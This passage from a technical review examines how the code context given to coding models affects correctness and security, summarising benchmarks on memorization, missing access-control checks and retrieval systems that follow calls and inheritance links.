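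Stronger evidence for the context view comes from code libraries that models hardly know. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, asked three models to write programs using ndonnx, a library for array calculations, and Numba, which speeds up Python and can run it on graphics chips. The models received either the task alone or the task with documentation for every library function it required. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

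| Model | ndonnx, task alone | ndonnx, with documentation | Numba, task alone | Numba, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

The documentation raised scores by 21 to 33 points on ndonnx and by 0.5 to 4 points on Numba. The researchers attribute the difference to strong hints in many of the Numba tasks about how to write the program, which let the larger models solve some of them from general knowledge.

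No model passed 60 percent of the tasks in either library, and Li and colleagues sorted examples of the remaining errors into three kinds. One program used a single function wrongly, by calling `len(x)` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support that call. A second passed the result of one function to another that expected a different shape. In the third, the model had to scale each row of a table to a given mean but used the row's sum instead of its mean, a mistake that library documentation would not have prevented.

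The first program also called `ndx.average`, which doesn't exist. The task was to average each number with its neighbours, but the supplied documentation covered only the array type and a function that returns the larger of two values. The model took a different approach from the reference solution and had no documentation for it. The researchers treat this as a failure with perfect documentation, but that documentation, like gold context, fits only one particular solution. Some failures that look like the model's fault are therefore retrieval misses.

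Some of the other failures may come from missing information about how people use the library, which definitions alone don't show. The researchers built MEMCoder, which runs each program and stores working examples and notes on past mistakes for later tasks. Adding it to existing retrieval methods raised Pass@1 by an average of 18.4 points without any change to the models, so some errors that looked like the model's limits came from this missing information.

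An older benchmark, REPOCOD, gives similar evidence. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects. GPT-4o wrote 11.3 percent of them correctly from the description alone and 22.8 percent when it also received the functions that the correct solution calls and the code just before the missing function. With similar functions found by an ordinary BM25 search, it got 27.3 percent right. The paper's best result, 28.6 percent, came from a search that used the correct solution as its query, which no real system could do.

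Similar code helped even on functions that use no other project code. GPT-4o scored 23.6 percent on these functions from the description alone and 39.3 percent with BM25's results. Similar functions presumably show the model how the project handles inputs and edge cases.

Liang and colleagues also grouped the functions by how many of their dependencies the search found. With BM25, GPT-4o solved 20 percent of functions when the search found none of their dependencies, 16 percent when it found up to half, and 41 percent when it found more than half. This resembles the jump in SWE-Explore, but here the groups contain different functions. The last group has only 73 functions, and functions whose dependencies are easy to find may also be easier to write.

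### More files, or more of each file

Studies that supply context usually judge it by recall, but higher recall can go with worse code. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave models one attempt to fix each issue in SWE-bench Verified, with no tools and a prompt that had room for 12 pieces of retrieved code. They compared two ways of choosing the 12 pieces from the same search results. One allowed a single piece from each file, so the prompt covered about 12 files. The other took the best-ranked pieces regardless of file, which usually meant several pieces from each of about five files.

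The first method included a file that needed fixing in 87.8 percent of the prompts, compared with 80.6 percent for the second. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.8 percent of the issues with the second method and 39.2 percent with the first, a difference of 38 issues out of 500 that would be very unlikely by chance. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, solved 12.8 percent with the second method and 9.2 percent with the first.

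A prompt that takes one chunk from each file can include the right file but miss the lines that matter, as in the earlier example where a chunk boundary separated `export` from the rest of `RecordExporter`. File recall would count that as a success, so a researcher who looked only at that metric would blame the model for any leak that followed.

Including more code from each file, rather than covering more files, didn't always help. With BM25 retrieval, prompts that covered more files did better by 3.2 points. When an agent could open any file, Adkins and Trapaidze detected no difference, presumably because the agent could read the rest of a file itself. Prompts with more code from each file also had fewer unrelated files, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

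More context helps when it fits in the prompt and follows the structure of the task. Adkins and Trapaidze discuss DeepDiscovery, a system from June 2026 that traces how the parts of a change connect across a codebase. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved from 70.4 to 78.6 percent, using prompts of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What the model already remembers

All these experiments use public code, which models may have partly memorized during training, so removing code from the prompt may do less harm than it would in a project that wasn't in the training data.

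In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such memorization in SWE-bench Verified. They showed each model a few sentences of an issue at a time, without access to the project, and had experts judge whether its answers contained details that could only have come from memory. Every model showed clear signs of memorization on more than 65 percent of the issues, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18 percent.

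The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the definitions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names, so the usual tests still worked.

The share of issues solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8 to 35.6 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.8 to 66.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped the most, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorization. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' results by 6.0 to 7.4 points, far more than any other single change. For the two models whose extra steps the researchers analysed, more than 80 percent of those steps were for finding and reading code.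 In one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

A disguise could also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since `Ledger` is a worse name than `Query` for something that queries a database. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3 percent) with or without the disguise. A drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five issues, so the unchanged score is weak evidence. The number of steps is stronger evidence. It rose by 8 percent on the new issues and by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most of the extra effort came from the loss of familiar names.

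Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, argues that a model's memory of public code can hide gaps in retrieval there, but not on a company's internal code. Public benchmarks may therefore understate both how often agents miss the code they need and how much each miss hurts their results. Ravuri's own test has only nine requests, so the support for this argument comes mostly from the disguised projects.

When Rahman and colleagues had models fill in real classes without the rest of the project, most did about as well on old classes as on new ones. This is some evidence against the idea that models do well by remembering code from training. Memory may help more with navigating a famous project than with writing an ordinary class.

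### Splitting the blame

A simple formula shows how the results fit together:

success = P(enough context) × P(correct given enough context) + P(not enough context) × P(correct anyway)

The last probability covers lucky guesses and remembered code. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Illustrative case | Enough context | Correct with enough | Correct without enough | Success now | Success with perfect context |
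|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, famous public project | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| Strong model, private project | 70% | 60% | 5% | 43.5% | 60% |
| Small model, private project | 70% | 15% | 5% | 12% | 15% |

In the first row, success is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The first two rows describe the same model with equally good search. Perfect context would add 16.5 points in the private project but only 6 in the public one, where the model's memory already fills many of the gaps. A researcher who tested only public code would conclude that context matters little.

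The private project also shows that the share of failures blamed on missing context depends on which failures are counted. The strong model fails on 56.5 percent of the tasks there. On 28 percent of all tasks, it had enough context and still got the answer wrong. On another 28.5 percent, it lacked context, but perfect context would fix only 16.5 points of those failures, because the model would get the remaining 12 wrong anyway. Missing context therefore accounts for about half of the failures if we count every one where context was missing, but 29 percent if we count only those that better context would fix.

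The gain from better context is the rise in P(enough context) multiplied by the difference between the chances of success with and without enough context. This explains why the weakest model gained the most from documentation in the ndonnx results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained more than GLM-4-Plus because it started from 12 percent instead of 35, not because it used the documentation better. GLM-4-Plus probably started higher because, as the larger model, it could guess more of the library from similar ones, such as the popular NumPy.

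Hydra's small gain is harder to explain. Recall is not the same as P(enough context), because a function may need all of its dependencies. If a function needs three definitions and the retriever finds each one independently, it would find all three about 16 percent of the time at 54 percent recall and about 78 percent of the time at 92 percent recall. In that case, a 62-point rise in complete context produced a 1.2-point rise in Pass@1, and having all the definitions barely improved the 7B model's chances. Alternatively, three definitions mixed with more than twenty irrelevant pieces may not be enough context for a model of that size. The results from Fedorov and colleagues, who added no irrelevant code, make the first explanation more likely for small models.

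The formula treats context as either enough or not, although a model with most of the code it needs may still have a fair chance. It also assumes that tasks with missing context are otherwise as easy as the rest. They are probably harder, since scattered code makes a bug harder to find and fix, so perfect context would add somewhat less than the table suggests.

The formula also predicts that missing context will matter more as models improve. If the strong model in the private project got 90 percent of tasks right with enough context instead of 60 percent, perfect context would add 25.5 points instead of 16.5 and fix 72 percent of the remaining failures instead of 29 percent. The results from Adkins and Trapaidze point in that direction, since the better choice of code added 7.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.6 for the weaker Qwen3.6-27B. But stronger models may also be better at finding the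 code they need, which would reduce how much perfect context could add.

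## What happens when the missing code is a security check?

A security check is easy to leave out because the feature works without it. If a model's context omits a login check, the model writes a page that opens, shows the right content and passes any test that uses a logged-in user. This mistake is harder to notice than one caused by a missing helper function, where the model often invents a name and the program crashes.

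Programmers also tend to keep such checks out of the code that relies on them. If fifty private pages on a site need the same login check, its programmers write the check once, in a parent class or in a wrapper, a function that runs another function and adds steps before or after it. They often do the same with code that cleans the text users send or logs who did what. The individual pages then contain no security code for a model to detect or copy.

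### A page with the wrong parent

In this constructed example, a website has public pages and pages for members:

```python
# page.py
class Page:
    def handle(self, request):
        return self.show(request)

# help_page.py
class HelpPage(Page):
    def show(self, request):
        return "How to use this site"

# member_page.py
class MemberPage(Page):
    def handle(self, request):
        if request.user is None:
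            return "Please log in."
        return super().handle(request)
```

Suppose the request is to add a page that shows the staff phone list, and the retriever supplies the first two files but not the third. A model would probably write:

```python
class PhoneListPage(Page):
    def show(self, request):
        return "\n".join(phone_list())
```

The only mistake is the word `Page`, which should be `MemberPage`. The request doesn't name a parent, so the model has to choose one, and `Page` is the only candidate in its context. Logged-in users see the same list with either parent, but with `Page`, visitors who aren't logged in see it too. As with the leaked private fields in the exporter example, Python reports no error. Looking up the new class's ancestors wouldn't help, because `Page` has no parent in the project and doesn't mention `MemberPage`.

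Similar mistakes turn up in real software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. Access control failures were the largest category, accounting for 339 of the 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities and affecting 64 percent of the applications. The paper traced 110 vulnerabilities of all kinds to a protection that the agent had applied in one part of the code but not in another. In some cases, new code skipped a check that the rest of the application enforced, as with the phone list. In others, the agent added a check but didn't update older code, which left 11 older request handlers open in one application. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the two kinds.

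Ordinary tests do little to catch such flaws. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents add 186 features to real Python projects. Of the solutions SWE-agent produced with Claude 4 Sonnet, 57 percent passed the functional tests, but only 11.8 percent passed both the functional and the security tests. The rate is presumably better for ordinary features, because human programmers had originally written each of these features with a vulnerability.

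### Reviewing a change with and without its context

*VulContextBench*, from September 2026, measures how much the surrounding code helps a model recognise a vulnerability when reviewing code rather than writing it. An agent receives a commit (a recorded change to a project) and a copy of the project at that point. It has to decide whether the change introduced a vulnerability and list the lines of code that support its answer.

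The usual way to find the commit that introduced a vulnerability is to trace the lines changed by a later fix back to the commit that added them, but that commit may only have moved or reformatted code that was already vulnerable. Li and colleagues started with 307 candidates from published datasets and their own search of vulnerabilities reported in 2026. They kept a commit only if the vulnerability had a public record and a real fix, the commit was its true origin and changed the vulnerable code itself, and an outsider could have reached the flaw at that point. Only 111 commits, from 83 projects in five languages, met all of these conditions.

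Two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.8 and the other GPT-5.5, then drafted the gold context separately. Both had the later fix and the published description of the vulnerability. An annotator checked every block of code that either agent proposed and wrote the final version, which averages about 120 lines per case.

To test whether this context was enough, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 either the change alone or the change with the gold context, but not the project, the fix or the description. It identified the vulnerability in 27.0 percent of samples with the change alone and in 75.1 percent with the gold context.

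The 48-point difference probably overstates the effect of missing context. The annotator and both agents knew the answer when they chose the code, so their selection points towards the flaw. The researchers didn't include a third condition with the same amount of other code from the project, which would have shown how much the selection helped. All 111 changes contain a vulnerability, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would raise a false alarm on a harmless change.

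Agents that had to find the context themselves opened most of it but cited much less. GPT-5.5 opened the smallest share of the gold code and cited the largest share. The agents' citations also depended on the role the code played. The table shows the average percentage of gold blocks that the seven models cited.

| Role of the code | Cited with the correct role | Cited with any role |
|---|---|---|
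| Lines that introduce the vulnerability | 41 | 62 |
| Path by which outside input reaches them | 23 | 42 |
| Place where the flaw does harm | 17 | 35 |
| Definitions, rules and settings elsewhere that the change depends on | 12 | 24 |

A login check in a parent class would usually belong in the last row, which the agents cited least. But that row also covers much other code, and Li and colleagues don't report how much of each kind the agents opened. A model can also use code without citing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 14 percent of the gold code, but in 75 percent of cases it correctly flagged the change as introducing a vulnerability.

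### Writing code with and without the project's checks

Several benchmarks test whether models write secure code inside real projects, but most don't vary the context in a way that isolates its effect. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used BM25 to choose the context for all 120 of its tasks. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) compared models given five functions chosen by BM25 to agents that could explore the project. On 318 tasks in C and C++, GPT-5 wrote code that was both correct and secure 39.3 percent of the time with the five functions and 51.3 percent as an agent in OpenHands. Most of the gain came from correctness, as the share of its code that passed the functional tests rose by 25.5 points and the share that passed the security test by only 4.7. The agent could also use its tools to refine its code, so better context may not explain the whole gain.

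*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared no retrieval with three retrieval methods on 105 Java tasks. Retrieval improved correctness but barely changed security. Without it, every model wrote code that was both correct and secure on fewer than 6 percent of the tasks, and the gains the paper highlights raised that share to at most 7.6 percent, or eight tasks. One method traced outside input through the program, which should suit security work. The researchers say it often did worse than text search because it left out utility functions and class hierarchies that the new code needed.

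The most direct evidence comes from *A.S.E 2.0*, a November 2026 study by Yu, Fan and colleagues. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects by removing the code that each fix had changed. Six models had to rewrite that code from a description that didn't mention security. For each task, experts had marked the project's safeguards, such as an input validation function or a permission rule. The researchers then changed only the context and checked whether the new code passed the functional tests and whether the original vulnerability had returned.

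The table shows some of the results in percent. Every model also received the rest of the file it was editing.

| Context added | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct and secure, access-control tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| Code that Claude Code selected | 63.8 | 16.3 | 2.9 |
| Similar code and general security advice | 58.8 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| Path of outside input, with the checks along it | 61.2 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
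| Safeguards and path marked by experts | 62.3 | 24.8 | 17.6 |

Access control tasks improved the most in relative terms with the experts' context, because permission rules are specific to each project and can't be inferred from general knowledge. But there were only 25 of these tasks, and the models still failed more than 80 percent of the time even when the prompt included the right rule. Simply adding more code didn't help. With about 118,000 tokens from the project in the prompt, 12.1 percent of the generated code was correct and secure, slightly less than with no added context.

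The researchers also removed one type of safeguard at a time from the experts' context, using three of the models. This lowered the share of correct and secure code by 3.9 to 8.1 points, and by 11.3 points when they removed the permission rule from access-control tasks. Replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length had nearly the same effect, so the drop came from losing the safeguard, not from a shorter prompt. Of the results that stopped being secure, 56 to 62 percent still passed the functional tests, so those tests missed most of the new security failures.

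One task, which closely resembles the phone list, came from OpenEMR, a program for medical records. Its page for amending a patient's record didn't check whether the user had permission. The permission rule was in a different file, and the most similar pages had no check. Given only the target file, the six models produced no secure code in 18 attempts. At most three attempts were secure with any retrieval method designed for correctness. With general security advice, some attempts checked only that the user was logged in, and others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who needed the page. With the experts' context, 12 of the 18 were secure. Four attempts included the right check but ran it after the program had processed the request.

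### What agents look for, and what they copy

Yu and colleagues also ran SWE-agent and Claude Code on these tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The agents read 16 to 26 times as much code as the retrieval methods supplied, but they saw the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36 percent of runs. They named something functional, such as a file format, in 71 percent of their searches and a security concept in 9 percent.

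This is well below the 73 to 92 percent of gold code that the reviewing agents in *VulContextBench* opened. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the review tasks count the changed code as gold context and show the agent the change. But the difference is expected, since the reviewers knew they were looking for a vulnerability and the writers had no hint that security mattered.

When a writing agent saw the safeguard and used it, 34.5 percent of its solutions were correct and secure. The rate was 15.8 percent when the agent saw the safeguard but didn't use it, and 12.7 percent when the agent never saw it. These runs weren't randomly assigned, so the tasks where agents found the safeguard may also have been easier.

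Existing code can also lead a model to leave out a security check. When Yu and colleagues added one insecure piece of similar code from the same project to the experts' context, the share of generated code that worked but was vulnerable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still in that context. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by 0.6 points.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found a larger effect with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They built 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects that differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average with the less secure version. The effect was much smaller in a separate test with 96 web applications, where insecure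 neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure code by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases, so they could often recognise a flaw they hadn't looked for while writing. Telling them to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In the website example, one existing members' page with the wrong parent could lead an agent to repeat the mistake, even if the agent had also read `MemberPage`.

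### Checks that a class inherits

None of these studies separately measures security checks that new code should inherit from a parent class. Yu and colleagues sort safeguards by what they do, not by whether they are in a parent class, a wrapper or an ordinary function. One of their 13 methods draws on imports, siblings and parents, presumably including parent classes. With that method, 12.3 percent of the generated code was correct and secure, no better than the 12.6 percent with no added context, but the researchers don't report how often it retrieved a parent that contained a check. The 11.3-point drop on access-control tasks is the closest available estimate of the effect of a missing inherited permission check. It may be too low for cases like the phone list, where the model only had to choose the right parent, not write or call the check itself.

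## Does following inheritance and call relations fix the problem?

Several newer systems look for the code that a task depends on instead of code that resembles the request, and they solve more tasks than similarity search alone. Following links from one piece of code to the next accounts for only a small part of the gain, adding 2 to 5 percentage points to Pass@1 in the experiments that isolate that step. None of these experiments shows whether inheritance links help.

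### Keeping definitions whole and predicting which ones matter

Hydra, built by Le-Anh and colleagues, changes both the index and the way the retriever picks from it. It parses every file and stores each function, class and module-level variable as one complete piece. When a request arrives, Hydra collects the pieces in the target function's file and in the files that file imports. A small neural network then reads the request with each piece in turn and estimates how likely the new function is to need that piece. Hydra keeps every piece with an estimated likelihood above 25 percent and adds the five pieces that BM25 ranks as most similar to the request.

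The researchers first tried the usual approach of training embeddings so that a function ends up close to the code it needs, but the training never converged. Their explanation is that one function may need two helpers while another needs only one of them, so the training data keeps pushing those helpers together and apart.

The 25 percent threshold comes from a score that the researchers calculated on a set of held-out examples:

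score = r₁ − 0.2 × (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₁ is the share of needed pieces that the network keeps, and r₀ is the share of unneeded pieces that it discards. The penalty is so mild that a network that keeps 95 percent of the needed pieces but discards only 75 percent of the unneeded ones loses 0.008 points. Le-Anh and colleagues wanted a mild penalty because they consider a missing definition far more damaging than an irrelevant one, but it helps explain why about nine in ten of the pieces Hydra's network returns on RepoExec are irrelevant.

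One RepoExec task shows the intended benefit. The model had to write `is_url`, which checks whether a text is a web address. The original code calls a helper, `is_full_string`, to make sure the input is a proper string. Hydra retrieved the helper and the model used it. When similarity search missed the helper, the model wrote its own check. For `snake_case_to_camel`, Hydra's network found the functions to call, and BM25 added a usage example, `camel_case_to_snake`, which calls the same kind of helpers.

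Most of Hydra's gain comes from indexing whole definitions instead of fixed-size chunks. That change nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's Pass@1 on DevEval and raised it by 6.8 points on RepoExec. The trained network and the similar code together added only 0.6 points on DevEval and 2.5 on RepoExec. With GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest model in the study, Hydra reached 43.6 percent on RepoExec, compared with 39.2 percent for the best older system and 21.6 percent with no retrieval. On DevEval, it beat that older system by one point.

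The researchers also removed one kind of code at a time from Hydra's search. Removing classes lowered Pass@1 by 2.5 to 3.8 points, depending on the model and benchmark. In three of the four combinations, that was a larger drop than removing functions or variables caused. Classes are therefore worth retrieving, but the classes here are mostly ones that a function uses directly, because the network learned only from direct use.

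With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Hydra also produced fewer `NameError`, `TypeError` and `AttributeError` failures than older systems, and relatively more `AssertionError` failures. Le-Anh and colleagues think this is because code with the right definitions runs far enough to reach a test's checks and then fails them. If so, supplying definitions removes errors that stop a program and exposes mistakes that weaker tests would not catch.

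### Walking a graph of the codebase

RepoScope, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, bases its predictions on how the project's own code makes calls, and it needs no training. Its graph links classes, functions and attributes by relations such as which class contains a method, what type a function returns, and which class inherits from which. It follows these links to build chains of up to five items, such as a class, one of its attributes, the attribute's type, and a method of that type.

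It then scores every item in a chain. With the published settings, the formula is

score = s + 2 × log₂(2c + 1)

where s is the item's similarity to the target function and c is the number of times that functions resembling the target call this item or items like it. Similarity can't exceed 1, while a single call adds about 3.2, so the calls dominate. RepoScope averages the scores along each chain and keeps the best five chains. The prompt also includes functions that call the target, similar functions and similar fragments of code.

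This scoring works well for helpers, because similar functions tend to call the same ones, but it works badly for parent classes. Suppose the target is the `_write` method of `CustomerExporter`. The functions most similar to it are the `_write` methods of other exporters, and none of them calls `export`. Unless `export` resembles something they do call, calls add nothing to its score, and the chain that leads up through `BaseExporter` to `export` would probably rank too low to keep.

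Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoScope with four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on DevEval and on CoderEval, a benchmark that also asks for single functions in existing projects. RepoScope beat the best competing system by 4.8 to 8.7 points on 207 CoderEval tasks and by 0.6 to 11.1 points on DevEval. When it used only the code that the target imports, without following any further links, it solved five fewer of the 207 CoderEval tasks with each of the two models they tried, a drop of 2.4 points. They didn't test removing only the inheritance links.

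RepoScope's CoderEval scores may be too high. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who built the competing DyRetriever, report that RepoScope's released program leaves the target function's tests in the searchable project, where they could reveal what the function should do. With those tests hidden, RepoScope scored 36.0 percent with GPT-4o mini on all 230 tasks, compared with 44.9 percent on 207 tasks in the original paper. Counting the 23 omitted tasks as failures would lower the original score only to 40.4 percent. The rerun also used a different embedding model, so hiding the tests may not explain the rest of the drop. On DevEval, the original and rerun scores were about the same.

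CatCoder, the Java and Rust system described earlier, gained about 5 points from a much narrower search. This kind of search is easier in languages where programmers declare types. But it goes only one step, so it can't reach a grandparent class.

An agent can also follow the links in a code graph itself. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent one tool that searches for names and keywords, one that follows links in the graph, and one that returns an item's full code. When the agent calls the link tool, it chooses the starting point, direction, number of steps and types of link. An agent that started at `CustomerExporter` and asked for inheritance links two steps up would get both `RecordExporter` and `BaseExporter` from one call. With text search, it would need at least one search for each.

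The test measured whether agents found the functions that a fix changes. With both agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LocAgent ranked all of those functions in its top ten for 77.4 percent of 274 SWE-bench problems, and OpenHands did so for 70.1 percent. On Loc-Bench, a set of 560 issues that the researchers collected partly to avoid ones that models had seen in training, LocAgent led by only one issue.

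Better lists of code locations didn't lead to many more fixes. When Chen and colleagues gave the editing stage of Agentless the locations LocAgent had found, instead of those Agentless had found, the share of problems with a complete top-five list rose from 58.4 to 73.4 percent. The share fixed at the first attempt rose from 26.3 to 27.9 percent, about four more problems, and the share fixed with ten attempts rose from 33.6 to 37.6 percent.

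The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. With all the links, the agent had a complete top-ten list for 196 problems. That fell to 182 with only containment links, which record which file or class a piece of code is in, and to 146 without the keyword search. Calls, imports and inheritance together therefore accounted for 14 problems, but the results don't show how many of those came from inheritance.

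### Letting the model choose the route

DyRetriever, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to pick some functions as entry points, based on the names of the project's files and functions. It always includes the target function's own file in this choice. It doesn't build a graph in advance.

From there the program repeats three steps, up to ten times:

```text
select   the model picks one function from the list of candidates
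visit    the program fetches that function's code
expand   the model reads the code and its file's import lines,
         and names the functions it calls, which become candidates
```

After each expansion, the program searches the project for every function the model named and drops those it can't find, which removes functions the model invented and functions from outside libraries. At the end, the model chooses the five most useful functions it visited, and the program adds them to the ten functions most similar to the request. This is how the program found `normpath`, which `parts` calls.

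In the paper's main comparison, the full system beat RepoScope by 4.4 to 7.8 points on CoderEval and by 1.9 to 3.8 points on DevEval, depending on the model. The researchers counted 209 of DevEval's 1,825 tasks as failures for every system because the original solutions failed the tests in their setup.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain comes from. The table gives Pass@1 in percent.

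| Code in the prompt | CoderEval, Qwen3-Coder-30B | CoderEval, GPT-4o mini | DevEval, Qwen3-Coder-30B | DevEval, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar functions only | 41.6 | 34.0 | 22.9 | 15.6 |
| Similar functions and the model's entry points | 46.5 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 25.8 |
| Similar functions and the functions found by following calls | 49.5 | 40.4 | 46.9 | 28.4 |

On DevEval, letting a model read the file tree and pick functions by name added 10 to 19 points. Following calls from those functions added another 2.6 to 4.5 points. A function's name is apparently a good clue to whether the function will help, at least for a model that can reason about names. A small trained embedding model doesn't make the same use of them.

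Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that DyRetriever's system is 7.4 times as fast as RepoScope. That figure includes the time to build each system's index, which averaged 875 seconds for RepoScope. A team that made several requests between code changes could build the index just once. Without the indexing time, RepoScope took 221 seconds and DyRetriever's system took 62, so DyRetriever's system would be about 3.5 times as fast.

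In exchange, it uses more tokens, about 13,000 per CoderEval task compared with 5,000 for RepoScope. Each of its CoderEval tasks cost $0.0039. DevEval tasks took about 112,000 tokens each with the same model, which would cost about three cents at the same average price.

### Showing the model the code that calls the function

InlineCoder, by Hu and colleagues, comes closest to solving the problem of `export` and `_write`, although its developers designed it for calls in general. The model first drafts the target function and lists the functions the draft calls. InlineCoder then finds the code that calls the target function and copies the draft into it in place of the call. It replaces the function's parameters with the caller's variable names and turns each `return` into an assignment.

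Suppose the model has drafted the one-line `_write` for `CustomerExporter`. If InlineCoder found the call in the parent's `export`, the result would look like this:

```python
def export(self, name):
    public = []
    for row in self._rows():
        public.append({key: value for key, value in row.items()
                       if not key.startswith("_")})
    self._store[name] = json.dumps(public)
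```

The context now shows that `_write` receives records after a different method has removed their private fields. A model given this context would have little reason to override `export`.

InlineCoder may or may not find the call. The researchers say it searches the project's syntax for places that invoke the target function. A search by name alone would find `self._write(...)` in the parent, but one that tries to determine which class `self` belongs to could miss it because of dynamic dispatch. InlineCoder also needs a target function, so it would help a model fill in `_write`, but not a model that has to write all of `CustomerExporter` and has no information yet about `_write`.

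InlineCoder also retrieves code that the draft might call, by returning every function whose name contains one of the names in the draft's list. A draft that calls `parse` would bring in `parse`, `parse_date` and `reparse_all`. InlineCoder then measures the model's confidence in its draft. Depending on that confidence, the last prompt includes an instruction to follow the draft, use part of it, or consider starting again.

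Hu and colleagues tested InlineCoder with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 mini. The gains they highlight, such as 29.7 percent more exact matches on RepoExec than the strongest competitor, are in how closely the generated text resembles the original code. Such measures can give a low score to a correct function written differently and a high score to a nearly identical one with a single wrong name. The drafting step also starts with the target function's direct dependencies, which the benchmarks supply, so the results don't show how InlineCoder would perform in a project where it had to find them.

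### Why a test of inheritance links found no gain

*SpIDER* (Chaudhari, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) is the one study that compares types of link. SpIDER ranks a project's functions by their similarity to a bug report and starts from the top five. It follows links from those to nearby functions, keeps the ones ranked in the top 500, and asks Claude Sonnet 4 which of them the fix must change. The functions the model selects replace the lowest-ranked ones in a list of 20.

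The table shows what percentage of the functions changed by the real fix were in the final list on the SWE-PolyBench benchmark. The last column gives the average number of tokens used to choose functions for each Python task.

| Links followed | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 31 | 52 | 29 | 0 |
| Containment | 49 | 36 | 60 | 35 | 12,900 |
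| Calls | 56 | 42 | 65 | 47 | 109,900 |
| Imports | 44 | 31 | 52 | 29 | 7,900 |
| Inheritance | 42 | – | – | – | 6,800 |
| Containment and calls | 60 | 42 | 66 | 48 | 110,100 |

The test behind the inheritance row could not have shown whether parent classes matter. SpIDER starts from functions and returns functions, while inheritance links join one class to another, so a search that may follow only inheritance links can't take a single step. Chaudhari and colleagues say this themselves. They ran the Python test as a check, got exactly the same functions as with no links, and left out the other languages because the result would have been the same.

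Getting from `_write` to the code that strips private fields takes two types of link:

```text
_write  ->  CustomerExporter  ->  RecordExporter  ->  BaseExporter  ->  export
       (is in)          (inherits from)      (inherits from)     (contains)
```

SpIDER could follow containment and calls together, but the study reports no results for containment and inheritance together. That combination might have shown little improvement anyway, because the benchmark gives credit only for functions that the fix changes, and a programmer adding a subclass usually reads the parent without editing it. The prompt also instructs Claude Sonnet 4 to reject neighbours that are merely related to the problem or called by the code. A parent class that the model needed only to read would therefore count as a mistake both when Claude selects neighbours and when the benchmark scores the result.

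Containment links did help, and they sometimes lead to the same kind of code as inheritance does. In one bug report for the Transformers library, a user noticed that nothing seemed to call the method `_clean_text`. Similarity search found `_clean_text` but not `tokenize`, the method in the same class that should have called it. SpIDER found `tokenize` by following containment links from `_clean_text` up to the class and back down.

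Extra functions can also do harm, because the list has a fixed length. The change in recall is

(needed functions added − needed functions pushed out) / (all needed functions)

In a case from Prettier, a code formatter, similarity search found the only function that needed changing, but many neighbours then pushed it off the list. An ancestor class also takes up space on the list, so it has to be more useful than whatever it replaces.

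Chaudhari and colleagues then checked whether better lists lead to more fixes. They ran mini-SWE-agent on part of SWE-bench Verified and let it see only the functions on the list, with no way to search for others. The table shows the percentage of problems it fixed.

| Functions on the list | Similarity search | With containment links | With call links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
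| 10 | 61.1 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| 15 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| 20 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

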